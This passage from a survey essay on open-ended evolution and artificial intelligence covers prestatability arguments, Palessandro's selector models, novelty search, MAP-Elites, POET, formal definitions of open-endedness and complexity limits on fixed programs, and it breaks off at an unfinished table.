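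Jaeger concedes that organisms obey the laws of physics and that computers can reproduce some of the dynamics of self-production. Researchers have done this with cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules) and with systems in which operations can rewrite the program's own rules. But he expects any such simulation to leave out part of what an organism could do, and cites mathematical arguments by Robert Rosen and others without going into them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) takes a stronger position, calling agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational".

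How much this limits artificial intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Jaeger counts choosing one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so a system that outperformed people at every task they gave it would still lack general intelligence if it never chose a task for itself. He accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks. If intelligence instead means competence at a wide range of tasks, a system needs its own goals only if it can't become competent without them.

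Jaeger's best argument that it does need them concerns relevance. To search for a solution, a program needs some way to choose where to look. But that choice is itself a problem, and solving it by search would require another choice about where to look, and so on. He says that even bacteria escape this regress, because they have evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. But if natural selection can produce such mechanisms in bacteria, it is unclear why selection among programs couldn't produce something similar. The programs in Tierra and Avida already have to get themselves copied to persist, although they don't have to build the computer they run on.

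Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI systems, mainly large language models, are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. In their view, true novelty comes from a process whose space of possibilities changes in ways nobody can predict, and they find this in the biosphere and in some human art. Longo also contrasts the way evolution and people produce new things with language models, which he describes as probability distributions over existing sequences of characters.

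A language model produces sequences of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and a simple rule can generate all of those up to any length. This makes the model look prestatable, but the same rule also generates every novel that a person could type. If a novel is unprestatable because of what it means to its readers, a machine's text might be unprestatable for the same reason. The difference between them then has to lie in how they were written, which leads back to Jaeger's claims about agency.

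*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* proposes that machines could get novelty from physical noise. Small numerical errors differ between runs, and a neural network can amplify them into different behaviour. This would make a model harder to predict but wouldn't add to the list of sequences it could produce, so the proposal does little to answer Roli, Succi and Kauffman.

### Palessandro's two selectors

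Kauffman's critics and supporters have lacked a definition of "unprestatable" precise enough to settle such questions. Andrea Palessandro (2026) provides one in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* and asks whether a system can be unprestatable even when its microscopic states and rules are fixed from the start.

He begins by noting that people can describe the same microscopic states in many ways. A macroscopic description sorts them into groups and ignores the differences within each group. Two bits, for example, have four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The variable "first bit" puts 00 and 01 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other. Using both bits as variables separates all four states. There are 15 ways to sort these four states into groups, and about 10.5 billion ways to sort the 16 states of four bits.

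Palessandro then distinguishes two questions. Formal prestatability asks whether a rule can generate a vocabulary of basic variables that is rich enough for every description the problem might require. Each description may use only finitely many of these variables. Dynamical prestatability takes such a vocabulary as given and asks whether some procedure can determine, for any variable in it, whether that variable will ever become relevant. His results are:

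| System | Formally prestatable? | Dynamically prestatable? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic and fully specified | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite, with every possible grouping allowed | No | Does not arise |
| Infinite, with the first selector | Yes | Yes |
| Infinite, with the second selector | Yes | No |

A finite system has only finitely many groupings, which could in principle all be listed. A deterministic system with finitely many states must also eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Following the system until its first repetition would therefore show which variables will ever matter. Because this could take longer than anyone can wait, Palessandro accepts that large finite systems may be unprestatable in practice.

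If a state is instead an endless sequence of bits, no vocabulary can generate every possible grouping of the states, because a rule can produce only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers, and there are more groupings than that. Palessandro warns against making too much of this result, since the overwhelming majority of these groupings have no apparent physical meaning. The result does not show whether some vocabulary can generate the groupings that matter to a fish.

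He therefore builds a system with a complete vocabulary. Its state is an endless sequence of bits g0, g1, g2 and so on. The first bit, g0, works as a display, while the others stay hidden and never change. At each step, a selector either copies a hidden bit to the display or picks nothing, which sets the display to 0.

Suppose the selector will pick g2, g5 and then g2 again over the next three steps. Predicting the display for those steps requires knowing only the bits g0, g2 and g5. Which variables are relevant therefore depends on the selector, and Palessandro compares two selectors.

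The first selector picks g1, g2, g3 and so on in order. Predicting two steps ahead requires g0, g1 and g2 at the start, then g0, g2 and g3, then g0, g3 and g4. The set of relevant variables never stops changing, but it is predictable that g1000 will matter, because the selector picks it at step 1,000.

The second selector runs every program in a numbered list of all computer programs, giving each its own number as input and switching among them so that none is delayed forever. When program n finishes, the selector picks gn. At all other steps it picks nothing.

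So gn becomes relevant if and only if program n eventually finishes. No procedure can decide this for every program. This is the halting problem, a classic result that goes back to Turing. Someone who runs the system for long enough will see every variable that becomes relevant, but has no general way to establish that a variable never will. All this happens even though the rules are fixed and every single step is computable. (Some researchers argue that undecidability of this kind is a condition for complexity to keep growing.)

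### What the model does to the contrast

Palessandro's second selector is fully a program, since nothing that happens during the run can change its rules. Yet there is no general way to work out which variables will be needed to describe its future. Fixed rules therefore don't guarantee that anyone could determine in advance everything that will matter in a program.

Defenders of Kauffman can reply that all the variables in this model are listed from the beginning, and the only uncertainty is which of them will come up. They could call that unusually severe unpredictability, but they would say that no such list exists for the biosphere.

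This fairly describes Kauffman's claim, which Palessandro's second model doesn't refute. But the screwdriver argument doesn't establish the claim, because a program can list every use that anyone could describe. The argument does make it plausible that nobody can tell which uses will matter, and Palessandro's model resembles the biosphere in that respect.

Defenders can also point out that real computers have finite memory, while the second selector needs unlimited memory to run all the programs on its list. A real computer that runs a fixed program without outside input is a finite deterministic system, so by Palessandro's result for such systems, everything about it is prestatable in principle. The question is then whether nature is any different.

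### A biosphere under fixed physical law

Suppose the laws of physics are fixed and define which states matter can be in. Then every arrangement of atoms that makes up a swim bladder was in the phase space before fish existed. If having fixed microscopic states is enough for a program's possibilities to be listed in advance, it is also enough for the biosphere's.

Longo and colleagues answer that the space of particle states is the wrong one for biology. Physicists choose their variables to suit the problem. When they developed thermodynamics, they described gases by pressure, volume and temperature and ignored the particles. Biologists, likewise, need to describe organs and what they do. This is reasonable, but anyone who compares the biosphere with a program must also describe the program's creatures by what they do, not by the bits in memory.

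Chance does not separate biological evolution from programmed evolution either. Longo and colleagues stress that many mutations come from quantum events that nothing determines. But Kauffman says that quantum mechanics fixes the set of possible outcomes even when it doesn't determine which one will occur. Random mutations can therefore make evolution unpredictable without adding to the microscopic possibilities, and a computer can also get random numbers from a quantum device. Palessandro proves his finite result only for deterministic systems, but a similar search works for a finite system with chance events if it follows every possible branch until no new states turn up.

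If nature had infinitely many states, it could be unprestatable in the strict sense, while no actual computer could be. This difference would come from nature's infinity and have nothing to do with life, since a computer with unlimited memory would have the same property.

So the argument about lists gives no reason to think that programs are bounded in a way that a biosphere under fixed physical laws is not. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that physical law governs everything organisms do, but Jaeger, at least, doesn't want to. He holds that organisms break no physical law and that nobody could derive their behaviour from physics. Palessandro's model shows how rules can be complete even when some questions about their consequences have no general answer, but the model uses a program to show this.

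### Agency, self-maintenance and a body

The differences that Jaeger describes remain, and they don't depend on whether anyone can list the possibilities. An organism that has to maintain itself will die if it ignores something important in its surroundings, even if nobody thought it was important. Selection by a written score, as in the chess tournament, favours only what raises that score. This is a good reason to doubt that a fixed score will lead to general intelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that programs competing to get copied will.

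Having a body in an open world matters even more for exaptation. Suppose a programmer represents a lung by a single number, the amount of oxygen it takes in. No mutation can turn this lung into a swim bladder, because it has no volume or weight. If the program simulates air, water and density instead, the lung will affect how the animal floats, even if the programmer never thought about buoyancy.

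Real objects have many effects that nobody intended. A steel screwdriver conducts electricity whether or not its maker knows what electricity is, so later generations could find a use for it that nobody in 1690 could have found. A simulated screwdriver conducts electricity only if the programmer has included electricity in the simulation. Each unintended effect is a possible starting point for a new function, so a simulation with few unintended effects gives evolution few starting points. Programmers can reduce this disadvantage by simulating more of the world, or avoid it by evolving physical devices. In one experiment with real circuits, evolution produced a radio receiver instead of the intended oscillator.

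## The view that open-ended evolution can be engineered

A machine tool normally makes parts that are simpler than the tool. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build something more complex than itself. His answer appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The machine has four parts:

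| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Constructor A | reads a description and builds whatever it describes |
| Copier B | duplicates a description without interpreting it |
| Controller C | runs A, then B, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine |
| Description φ(A + B + C) | contains the instructions for building A, B and C |

To reproduce, the machine runs its constructor, which reads the description and builds a second A, B and C. The copier then duplicates the description and the controller attaches the duplicate, so the new machine can reproduce as well. If the description also covers an extra device, D, the machine A + B + C builds A + B + C + D, which is more complex than its parent. The constructor works as before but reads a longer description.

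Dembski would ask who wrote the description of D, but in von Neumann's scheme nobody has to write it. A copying error in that description changes D in the offspring, and later generations inherit the error, so selection can build up D piece by piece. This refutes the idea that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, but it doesn't show that useful errors will keep occurring.

Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros believe that the right program could keep producing new things indefinitely. In their O'Reilly article, they called open-endedness "eminently achievable" because a process may be much simpler to write down than the things it produces. The brain has trillions of connections, yet the evolutionary process behind it might fit into a short program. They also see no obvious reason why life on Earth should be the only possible example of open-endedness, any more than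 birds are the only possible fliers.

### Objectives that mislead

If a short program could produce open-ended evolution, it is odd that nobody has written one. Stanley and Lehman blame the fixed objective that most evolutionary algorithms pursue. They argue that the steps towards a hard goal often don't resemble the goal, so a program that rewards only resemblance discards them. Suppose a program selects simulated animals for walking speed, and one of them develops something like an early wing. The program discards that animal unless it also walks faster. An objective is deceptive if rewarding apparent progress towards it steers the search away from the routes that would reach it. If they are right, artificial evolution stalls because of its fitness function, which can be replaced, and not because it is programmed.

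Lehman and Stanley tested the idea in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), using simulated robots controlled by evolving neural networks. Each robot had a limited time to find its way through a maze. The conventional version scored a robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out. In the hard maze, a dead end came close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. Robots that drove into the dead end scored well, and small changes to their path only lowered the score.

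The alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal:

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarise what it did. In the maze, these were the coordinates of the robot's final position.
2. It compares the descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and finds the k nearest ones, y1 to yk.
3. It calculates the candidate's novelty as the mean distance to these neighbours, (1/k) × [d(x, y1) + … + d(x, yk)].
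4. The most novel candidates leave the most offspring, and the program adds some of them to the archive.

With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 metres away has a novelty of 11, even if it ends up further from the goal. Once many robots have visited the dead end, another robot that goes there has almost no novelty.

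In the hard maze, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the conventional search. Like novelty search, random search ignores the goal, but it does not use what earlier robots did.

The maze does suit novelty search. The robots can't leave it, so a population that keeps spreading out is likely to come across the goal, and two coordinates capture most of what matters. In an open field, robots could count as novel forever by driving off in other directions. Walking is a less favorable test because no walls confine the search. Stanley, Lehman and Soros report that novelty search, starting from two-legged robots that couldn't walk, produced significantly better gaits on average than breeding for the best walkers. So the walls alone don't explain the maze result, though neither experiment suggests that ignoring the objective helps with every problem.

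### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour it has already seen. Quality diversity methods add that pressure by looking for the best candidate of each kind. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, does this with a grid:

1. The designer chooses the features that distinguish behaviours, such as a robot's step length and the height of its body, and divides each into ranges. Ten ranges for each feature give a grid of 100 cells.
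2. The program generates some random candidates, tests them, and places each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two candidates belong in the same cell, it keeps the one that performs better.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the occupant with a mutation and tests the copy.
4. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own behaviour if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise the program discards it.
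5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 for as long as the designer lets it run.

A mutated copy can land in a different cell from its parent. For example, a mutant of a slow, crouching robot might take long strides, and it then competes only with other long-striding robots. It survives if it is the best of them, even if it is much slower than the fastest robot in the grid. Its descendants may later move into other cells and beat the robots there. The archive therefore preserves intermediate steps that a single ranking would eliminate.

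*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes direct evidence that such detours matter. A related system, the Innovation Engine, evolves images and keeps the best one for each category that an image-recognition network can recognize. The ancestors of a successful image often came from seemingly unrelated categories, and the search had to pass through these to do well in some of the others. Quality diversity also has practical uses. Clune, Mouret and two colleagues evolved a large collection of walking gaits for a robot in a single run, so that the robot could quickly find one that still worked after being damaged.

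Stanley, Lehman and Soros accept that all these methods stop producing anything interesting within days. A robot can walk in only so many ways, and a maze has only so many places to go. Strange, jittery movements can continue almost forever, but the researchers don't count them as the kind of novelty they want. So even without an objective, the problem itself limits how much interesting novelty these methods can produce.

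### Evolving the problems as well

In nature, solutions create new problems. Trees were a new way to survive, and they also made it possible for giraffes to live by eating their leaves. Soros and Stanley built this into four conditions that they proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution:

- Individuals must do something non-trivial before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways to meet this requirement.
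- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- Their potential size and complexity must have no limit in principle.

Stanley later relaxed the condition about individual decisions, allowing every individual to interact with every other one instead if the computer can handle it. The four conditions are a hypothesis, and meeting them wouldn't guarantee success. But they all concern how someone writes the program, and none requires a process that can't be programmed. The hardest to meet is probably that complexity has no limit, since memory is finite, though the condition only requires this "in principle".

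In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes together with robots that solve them. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. This method, minimal criterion coevolution, needs neither a behaviour descriptor nor an archive. The mazes grew more complex and the robots kept solving them. Stanley, Lehman and Soros imagine that a billion years of this might produce mazes the size of the solar system, but they doubt that this would satisfy the most ambitious idea of open-endedness. In Taylor's terms it looks exploratory, because larger mazes are not a new kind of thing.

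The method also has two practical weaknesses. Once a robot has solved a maze, nothing rewards a better solution. The program also deletes any new maze that no robot can solve immediately, even if a robot could have learned to solve it with a little practice.

POET, by Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, addresses both. It pairs each environment with an agent that learns to cope with it. The environments are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and the agents are neural networks that control a two-legged walker. An agent earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body or using force, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. Eight numbers describe a course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.

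The run begins with flat ground and an untrained agent. The program then repeats four operations:

1. **Mutation.** It copies courses whose agents score at least 200 and changes some of their numbers, for example by making the gaps 0.4 units wider.
2. **Admission.** Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's agent. The program rejects the course if this agent scores below 50 or above 300, because the course is then too hard or too easy. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using the mean distance between a course's numbers and those of its five nearest neighbours among all present and past courses. It tries the existing agents on the most novel courses, checks the limits again and admits a few. When there are more than 20 courses, the oldest leave.
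3. **Optimisation.** Each agent practises on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the network towards the versions that did best.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, the program tries all the other agents on each course, both as they are and after one step of practice there. If one of them beats the current agent, a copy takes over.

Transfer helped one agent that had learned to shuffle along a flat course on its knees. Nothing on that course required it to stand up. The program put a copy of the agent on a new version of the course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The program then transferred this upright walker back to the flat course. After 3,000 iterations, it scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training. Across three full runs, the program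 tried to replace an agent in this way about 18,900 times per run, and roughly half of the attempts succeeded.

Wang and colleagues compared POET with simpler methods:

| Comparison | What the method lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training directly on a hard course | easier courses and transfer | best scores from 13.6 to 39.6 on five courses, far below 230 |
| Training on a series of gradually harder courses | other branches and repeated transfer | often solved the easiest group of targets but fell short on harder ones |
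| POET without transfer | transfer between courses | solved no courses in the hardest group |

Agents that trained directly on a hard course typically learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. Stopping avoided the penalty for falling, and any attempt to cross at first lowered the score, which makes this a good example of a deceptive objective. The gradual training had as much computation as POET had spent on the same target and its ancestors, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

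The first two comparisons favour POET in one respect, because the researchers chose the targets from courses POET had already solved. POET could work on any course where it made progress, while the other methods had to solve specific ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The comparisons show that detours can lead to solutions for some courses that direct training can't solve, but not that POET would do better on a course someone else chose. The version without transfer is a fairer comparison, since it also generated its own courses.

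### More varied ground and a running count

The original POET was bound to run out of new courses because it described each one with eight numbers, and each number had a maximum. It also used these numbers to measure novelty. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) point out that such a measure confines the search to possibilities someone has written down beforehand. They replaced both the way courses were described and the way novelty was measured.

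The new measure of novelty depends on how the agents perform. The program tests all current and archived agents on a course, treating all very low scores as the same failure and all very high scores as the same success. It then ranks the agents and converts the ranks into numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose agents A, B and C receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground. On a course with stumps the order is reversed, because C, which walks inefficiently with one leg raised, can step over the stumps. The distance between the two courses is the square root of 1² + 0² + 1², or about 1.41. If a course looks quite different from flat ground but the agents rank in the same order, the distance between the two is zero.

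This measure isn't defined in terms of stumps or gaps, so it could work for problems unrelated to walking. But it depends on the agents. If none of them has a skill that helps with a new feature of a course, that feature won't change their ranking and won't count as novel.

The researchers generated the courses with small neural networks that calculate the height of the ground at each point. Evolution can add to these networks, so the landscapes can become increasingly detailed rather than being limited to a few types of obstacle with fixed maximum sizes.

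They also introduced a running count of new courses that the system had created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents produced up to that point, and if some agent later solved it. In the original POET the count levelled off near 20,000 iterations, while in the enhanced version it kept rising. Replacing a designed part therefore removed a limit it had imposed. However, a rising count in a finite experiment can't show that the process would never stop, and every course was still terrain for the same two-legged walker.

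In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that evolution around a fixed task, such as winning at Go, will never lead to an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environments must change, and ultimately the reward must too. POET changes the terrain but always rewards forward movement, so by their own account it isn't enough. They suggest evolving the reward along with the terrain but leave this to future work.

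### Novel and learnable

POET's count works only for systems that create and solve courses. In 2024, Soros and colleagues noted that the field still had no agreed general measure of open-endedness. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness for any system, evolutionary or not. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be organisms, designs, scientific papers or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the expected value.

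The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

So if the observer stops learning at any point, something even harder to predict always lies ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

This means that seeing more of the past always makes a future artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions.

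Their example of a system that fails the definition is a television showing random noise. Once an observer has learned how often each shade occurs, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the novelty ends. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, the observer may see new things but can't use the old patterns to predict the next, so the system isn't learnable. The definition therefore excludes endless noise without a separate rule about what is interesting.

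The definition is weaker than it looks, because the errors may grow by smaller and smaller amounts. Suppose that

E[ℓ(t, T)] = (1 − 2^(−T)) / (t + 1).

This error increases with T for a fixed t and decreases with t for a fixed T, so it meets both conditions, but it never exceeds 1. An observer who has seen every earlier artifact has an expected error of about 0.1 just before artifact 10 and about 0.01 just before artifact 100. A system can therefore count as open-ended forever even though each new artifact surprises this observer less than the last.

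A system may be open-ended for one observer but not another. Hughes and colleagues discuss DeepMind's Go programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves. Human experts found the new strategies surprising and could learn from them. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never find them novel, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. The authors call the observer a "free parameter", but for AI research they give priority to human observers.

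They also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. DeepMind's agent AdA trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring new abilities, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits on the tasks and on the size of the agent's network. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can handle all the terrain it can generate.

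Others have since used the term more loosely. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition of Hughes and colleagues, but also applies "open-ended AI" to a broader class that includes language models with added memory. Systems in this class needn't satisfy the formal conditions, so calling a system open-ended doesn't establish that it will keep producing new things.

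### From open-endedness to superhuman AI

Hughes and colleagues use their definition to argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended:

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. So a system that surpasses people across the board must be capable of open-ended invention too.

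They add that training on a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to provide this ability. People rarely record every step that led to a discovery, including the false starts. A system also has to respond to what an observer has already seen if it is to keep producing things that are new to that observer. The authors therefore recommend combining large AI models with a process like science, in which the system forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results.

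The argument is convincing for a system meant to replace scientists and inventors. A machine that only repeated what people already knew wouldn't outperform them at research. But such a system would need to be open-ended only for a limited time, since it could outperform every living scientist for a century before it stopped producing new ideas.

The learnability condition causes another difficulty. If a machine's inventions became so advanced that people could learn nothing from them, the machine would no longer be open-ended to human observers, although it might be more intelligent than ever. Hughes and colleagues regard this as a safety problem, since people can't oversee what they don't understand. They also point out that such a machine might still be open-ended by its own judgment. So superhuman AI may have to be open-ended to some observer, but that observer needn't be human.

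Clune has a more specific plan for reaching general AI. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, programs that would start from simple conditions and produce a general AI largely by themselves. They have three parts:

- a search for the structure of the neural networks, so that people don't have to design it;
- a search for the learning algorithms that the networks use;
- automatic generation of the environments or data from which they learn.

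POET is an early attempt at one part of Clune's plan, generating environments. People chose its agents' network structure and learning method, so the other two parts are missing. Clune's plan doesn't depend on endless novelty. As Hughes and colleagues observe, an AI-generating algorithm whose objective was to pass the Turing test could stop producing anything new once it succeeded. Conversely, AlphaGo kept surprising human experts but could only play Go.

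### The parts that people still design

Critics can object that these approaches only move human design from the objective to other choices. Someone chose the coordinates that serve as a behaviour descriptor in the maze, the features of the MAP-Elites grid, the way POET represents a course, and the observer in the definition. If a fixed objective limits what evolves, these choices might too.

A descriptor determines which differences earn a reward. When the maze program records only where a robot stops, it treats two robots that take different routes to the same place as identical. Skilful driving can still evolve if it helps robots reach new places, but the program never rewards it directly. Enhanced POET's ranking of agents is less restrictive because it changes as new agents evolve, but it still relies on scores from a reward that people wrote.

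The encoding of the environment imposes a stricter limit. A network that calculates the height of the ground can produce hills that nobody has imagined, but it can't produce water, tools or a second walker. The simulated lung with no weight had the same problem. Packard and colleagues report a related distinction by Steen Rasmussen and Paolo Sibani, who hold that machine learning always explores a space of fixed size, while evolution can expand the space. Which of these fits POET again depends on the level at which one describes it.

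The observer, by contrast, imposes no limit as long as it only watches. Hughes and colleagues require that people choose the observer's measure of error without knowing the system, so that nobody can tailor the measure to make the system look open-ended. An observer can also learn its categories as it goes. Packard and colleagues describe a study of technology in which a learning algorithm tracked new patents and identified new clusters of industries when they became statistically significant. People designed the algorithm, but its design did not limit what inventors could patent.

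This changes when the observer becomes part of the system and helps determine what survives. Hughes and colleagues call such an observer a proxy observer, and suggest that a language model could serve as one by judging which results people would find interesting. Whatever the observer overlooks is likely to disappear, much as a fitness function eliminates the early stages of a wing.

These choices don't put the answers into the program. POET's designers set limits on the gaps and stumps, but they didn't know how to make a walker cross them, and direct training failed to produce a walker that could.

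The objection is stronger as a prediction that each system will run out of new things when it reaches the limits of its designed parts. Stanley, Clune and Hughes largely agree, since they think novelty search, POET and AdA ran out because of how narrow the problems were or the size of the agents. They respond by replacing the narrowest part and trying again. Hughes and colleagues mention the internet as one option for the environment, because it is varied and keeps growing. People would then supply much of the novelty, which would make it harder to tell how much the program had produced.

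## Can the output of a fixed program keep growing in complexity?

Suppose that a program's rules and starting state are fixed and that it receives nothing from the internet or any other outside source while it runs. Two mathematical limits then apply. With finite memory, the program eventually repeats itself, and even with unlimited memory, its output always has a fairly short description. These limits restrict intelligence much less than they seem to.

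### Finite memory

Palessandro's result for finite systems relies on the fact that a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so it returns to an earlier state within 2^n steps.

A machine with a hundred bits of memory has about 1.3 × 10^30 states. At 10^18 steps per second, it would need about 40,000 years to go through all of them before repeating, and each additional bit would double that time. Most rules repeat much sooner because they reach only a few of the states.

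Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, base a definition of open-endedness on this limit. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment", and they count the organism as open-ended if it meets two conditions:

1. Its states, or the rules that change them, go on for longer without repeating than an isolated system of the organism's size could.
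2. Its sequence of states is one that no isolated system of that size with a fixed rule would produce.

An isolated organism can't meet these conditions, so the definition requires two parts that interact. For example, a lamp that is either on or off holds one bit, so with a fixed rule and no outside influence it repeats within two steps. If a timer that repeatedly counts from 0 to 7 switches the lamp at every 0, the lamp stays off for eight steps, then on for eight, and repeats only after 16. The lamp's next state now depends on the timer as well as on whether the lamp is on. This environment delays repetition but can't prevent it, because the lamp and timer have four bits between them and the pair must repeat within 2^4 = 16 steps.

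The lamp meets both conditions, which shows how little they require. Adams and colleagues themselves call their criteria minimal.

They tested the definition on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. The organism was a row of three to seven cells, and its rule could change at every step. The table gives the share of sampled runs that met both conditions:

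| What changed the organism's rule | Environment | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| its own state and rule, and the environment | as wide as the organism | 0.02% | 3.41% | 1.06% |
| its own state and rule, and the environment | 2.5 times as wide | 28.14% | 8.64% | 5.34% |
| the environment alone | always 8 cells | 42.47% | 10.43% | 0.7% |
| chance | random noise | 7.42% | 2.76% | 0.0005% |

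Adams and colleagues found no successes in the longer rows they tried when chance or the environment alone was in control. They conclude that organisms whose rules depend partly on their own state do best as systems grow, and they see the same self-reference in living things. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because one environment stayed at eight cells while the others grew with the organism. The organisms also did not reproduce or compete.

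In the deterministic versions that Adams and colleagues studied, the rule changed by a fixed procedure. The organism and its environment together were therefore an ordinary fixed program with a part whose rules changed. They nevertheless describe changing rules as a radical departure from physics, where the laws stay fixed.

### How much a longer run can add

If memory is unlimited, the program never has to repeat, but the second limit still applies. It concerns Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant.

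Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, derive the limit in one step. To describe a system's state after t steps, write a program that contains the rule, the starting state and the number t. The program applies the rule t times and prints the result. Its length can't be less than K, so

K(state at t) ≤ K(rule) + K(start) + K(t) + c,

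where c is the length of the instructions that combine the three pieces.

Only K(t) can grow during the run, and it grows very slowly. A number around 10^18 has 60 binary digits. The program must also mark where the number ends, which takes about 13 more bits in a simple code. A run of 10^18 steps therefore adds at most about 73 bits, or about nine characters of plain text. Doubling the length of the run adds about one more bit.

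The limit still rises forever, and even a trivial program can produce strings of ever greater complexity. One such program lists every string of bits, starting with 0, 1, 00 and 01. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given value, because only finitely many programs are that short. The list must therefore keep reaching strings more complex than any before. If open-endedness only requires that greater complexity always lies ahead, this program is open-ended. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that every system with infinitely many different states passes this test, so the test is too weak to identify anything like evolution.

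They therefore propose strong open-ended evolution, which also requires that complexity never falls by much. The listing program does not meet this requirement because it regularly returns to very simple strings, such as a million zeros.

### Random mutations and outside data

Random mutations raise the limit. If a run uses r random bits, a program that reproduces the result may need to contain all r of them. Choosing one of 1,024 positions at random takes 10 bits, so choosing positions for a billion mutations takes ten billion bits.

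Most of this extra complexity may be noise, though, since random strings have the highest K. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish objects that people regard such strings as containing no information. He proposes taking a string's length in bits and subtracting the part that could vary without changing the string's meaning. Suppose an artificial organism consists of 80 instructions, each chosen from 32 possibilities, and 20 of the instructions could be anything without affecting its behaviour. Each instruction takes five bits, so the organism's complexity is 60 × 5 = 300 bits instead of 400. A random string has zero complexity on this measure, because nearly every other string is equally meaningless.

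Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a short formula that turns a small starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The ten billion bits in the example then shrink to the length of the seed, perhaps 64 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that cryptographers believe they can build generators whose output no reasonably fast program can tell from truly random numbers. If an evolutionary run did noticeably worse with such a generator, the run itself would be a way to tell the two apart. Evolution should therefore work as well as before, even though the limit on K has dropped by almost ten billion bits. This makes K a poor guide to what evolution can achieve.

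Outside data also raises the limit, and it can contain facts that no amount of computation would supply. A closed program can't produce a Hungarian dictionary by running longer unless its rule or starting state already contains the information. This restricts what an isolated system can know, but it probably matters less for how complex life can become. Adams and colleagues point out that the biosphere receives fairly uniform energy from the Sun and the Earth, and they infer that most of the biosphere's complexity arises within it.

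### Short programs with great abilities

Unlike the contents of a dictionary, which depend on historical accidents, the best move in a chess position follows from the rules. A program of a few pages could play chess perfectly by searching every possible game to its end. The complete list of its moves therefore has a K hardly greater than that of the rules of chess. This is true even though no real computer could finish the search, because K does not depend on running time.

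The same is true of the 600-digit number with two unknown prime factors. A few lines of code can try every possible divisor and will eventually find the factors of any number. In general, a short program can solve any problem that has a solution if another short program can check the answers. So a limit on K doesn't limit competence at such tasks, although a short program may take too long to complete them.

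Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as, roughly, the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes nearly the same definition from Moshe Koppel. Koppel's own measure, sophistication, separates structure from noise. For example, an efficient description of a record of 1,000 coin tosses with 700 heads first names the set of all such sequences, then says which member of the set this one is. The first part describes the structure and the second the noise. Sophistication is the length of the first part in a description that is close to the shortest possible.

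The three measures give quite different results:

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
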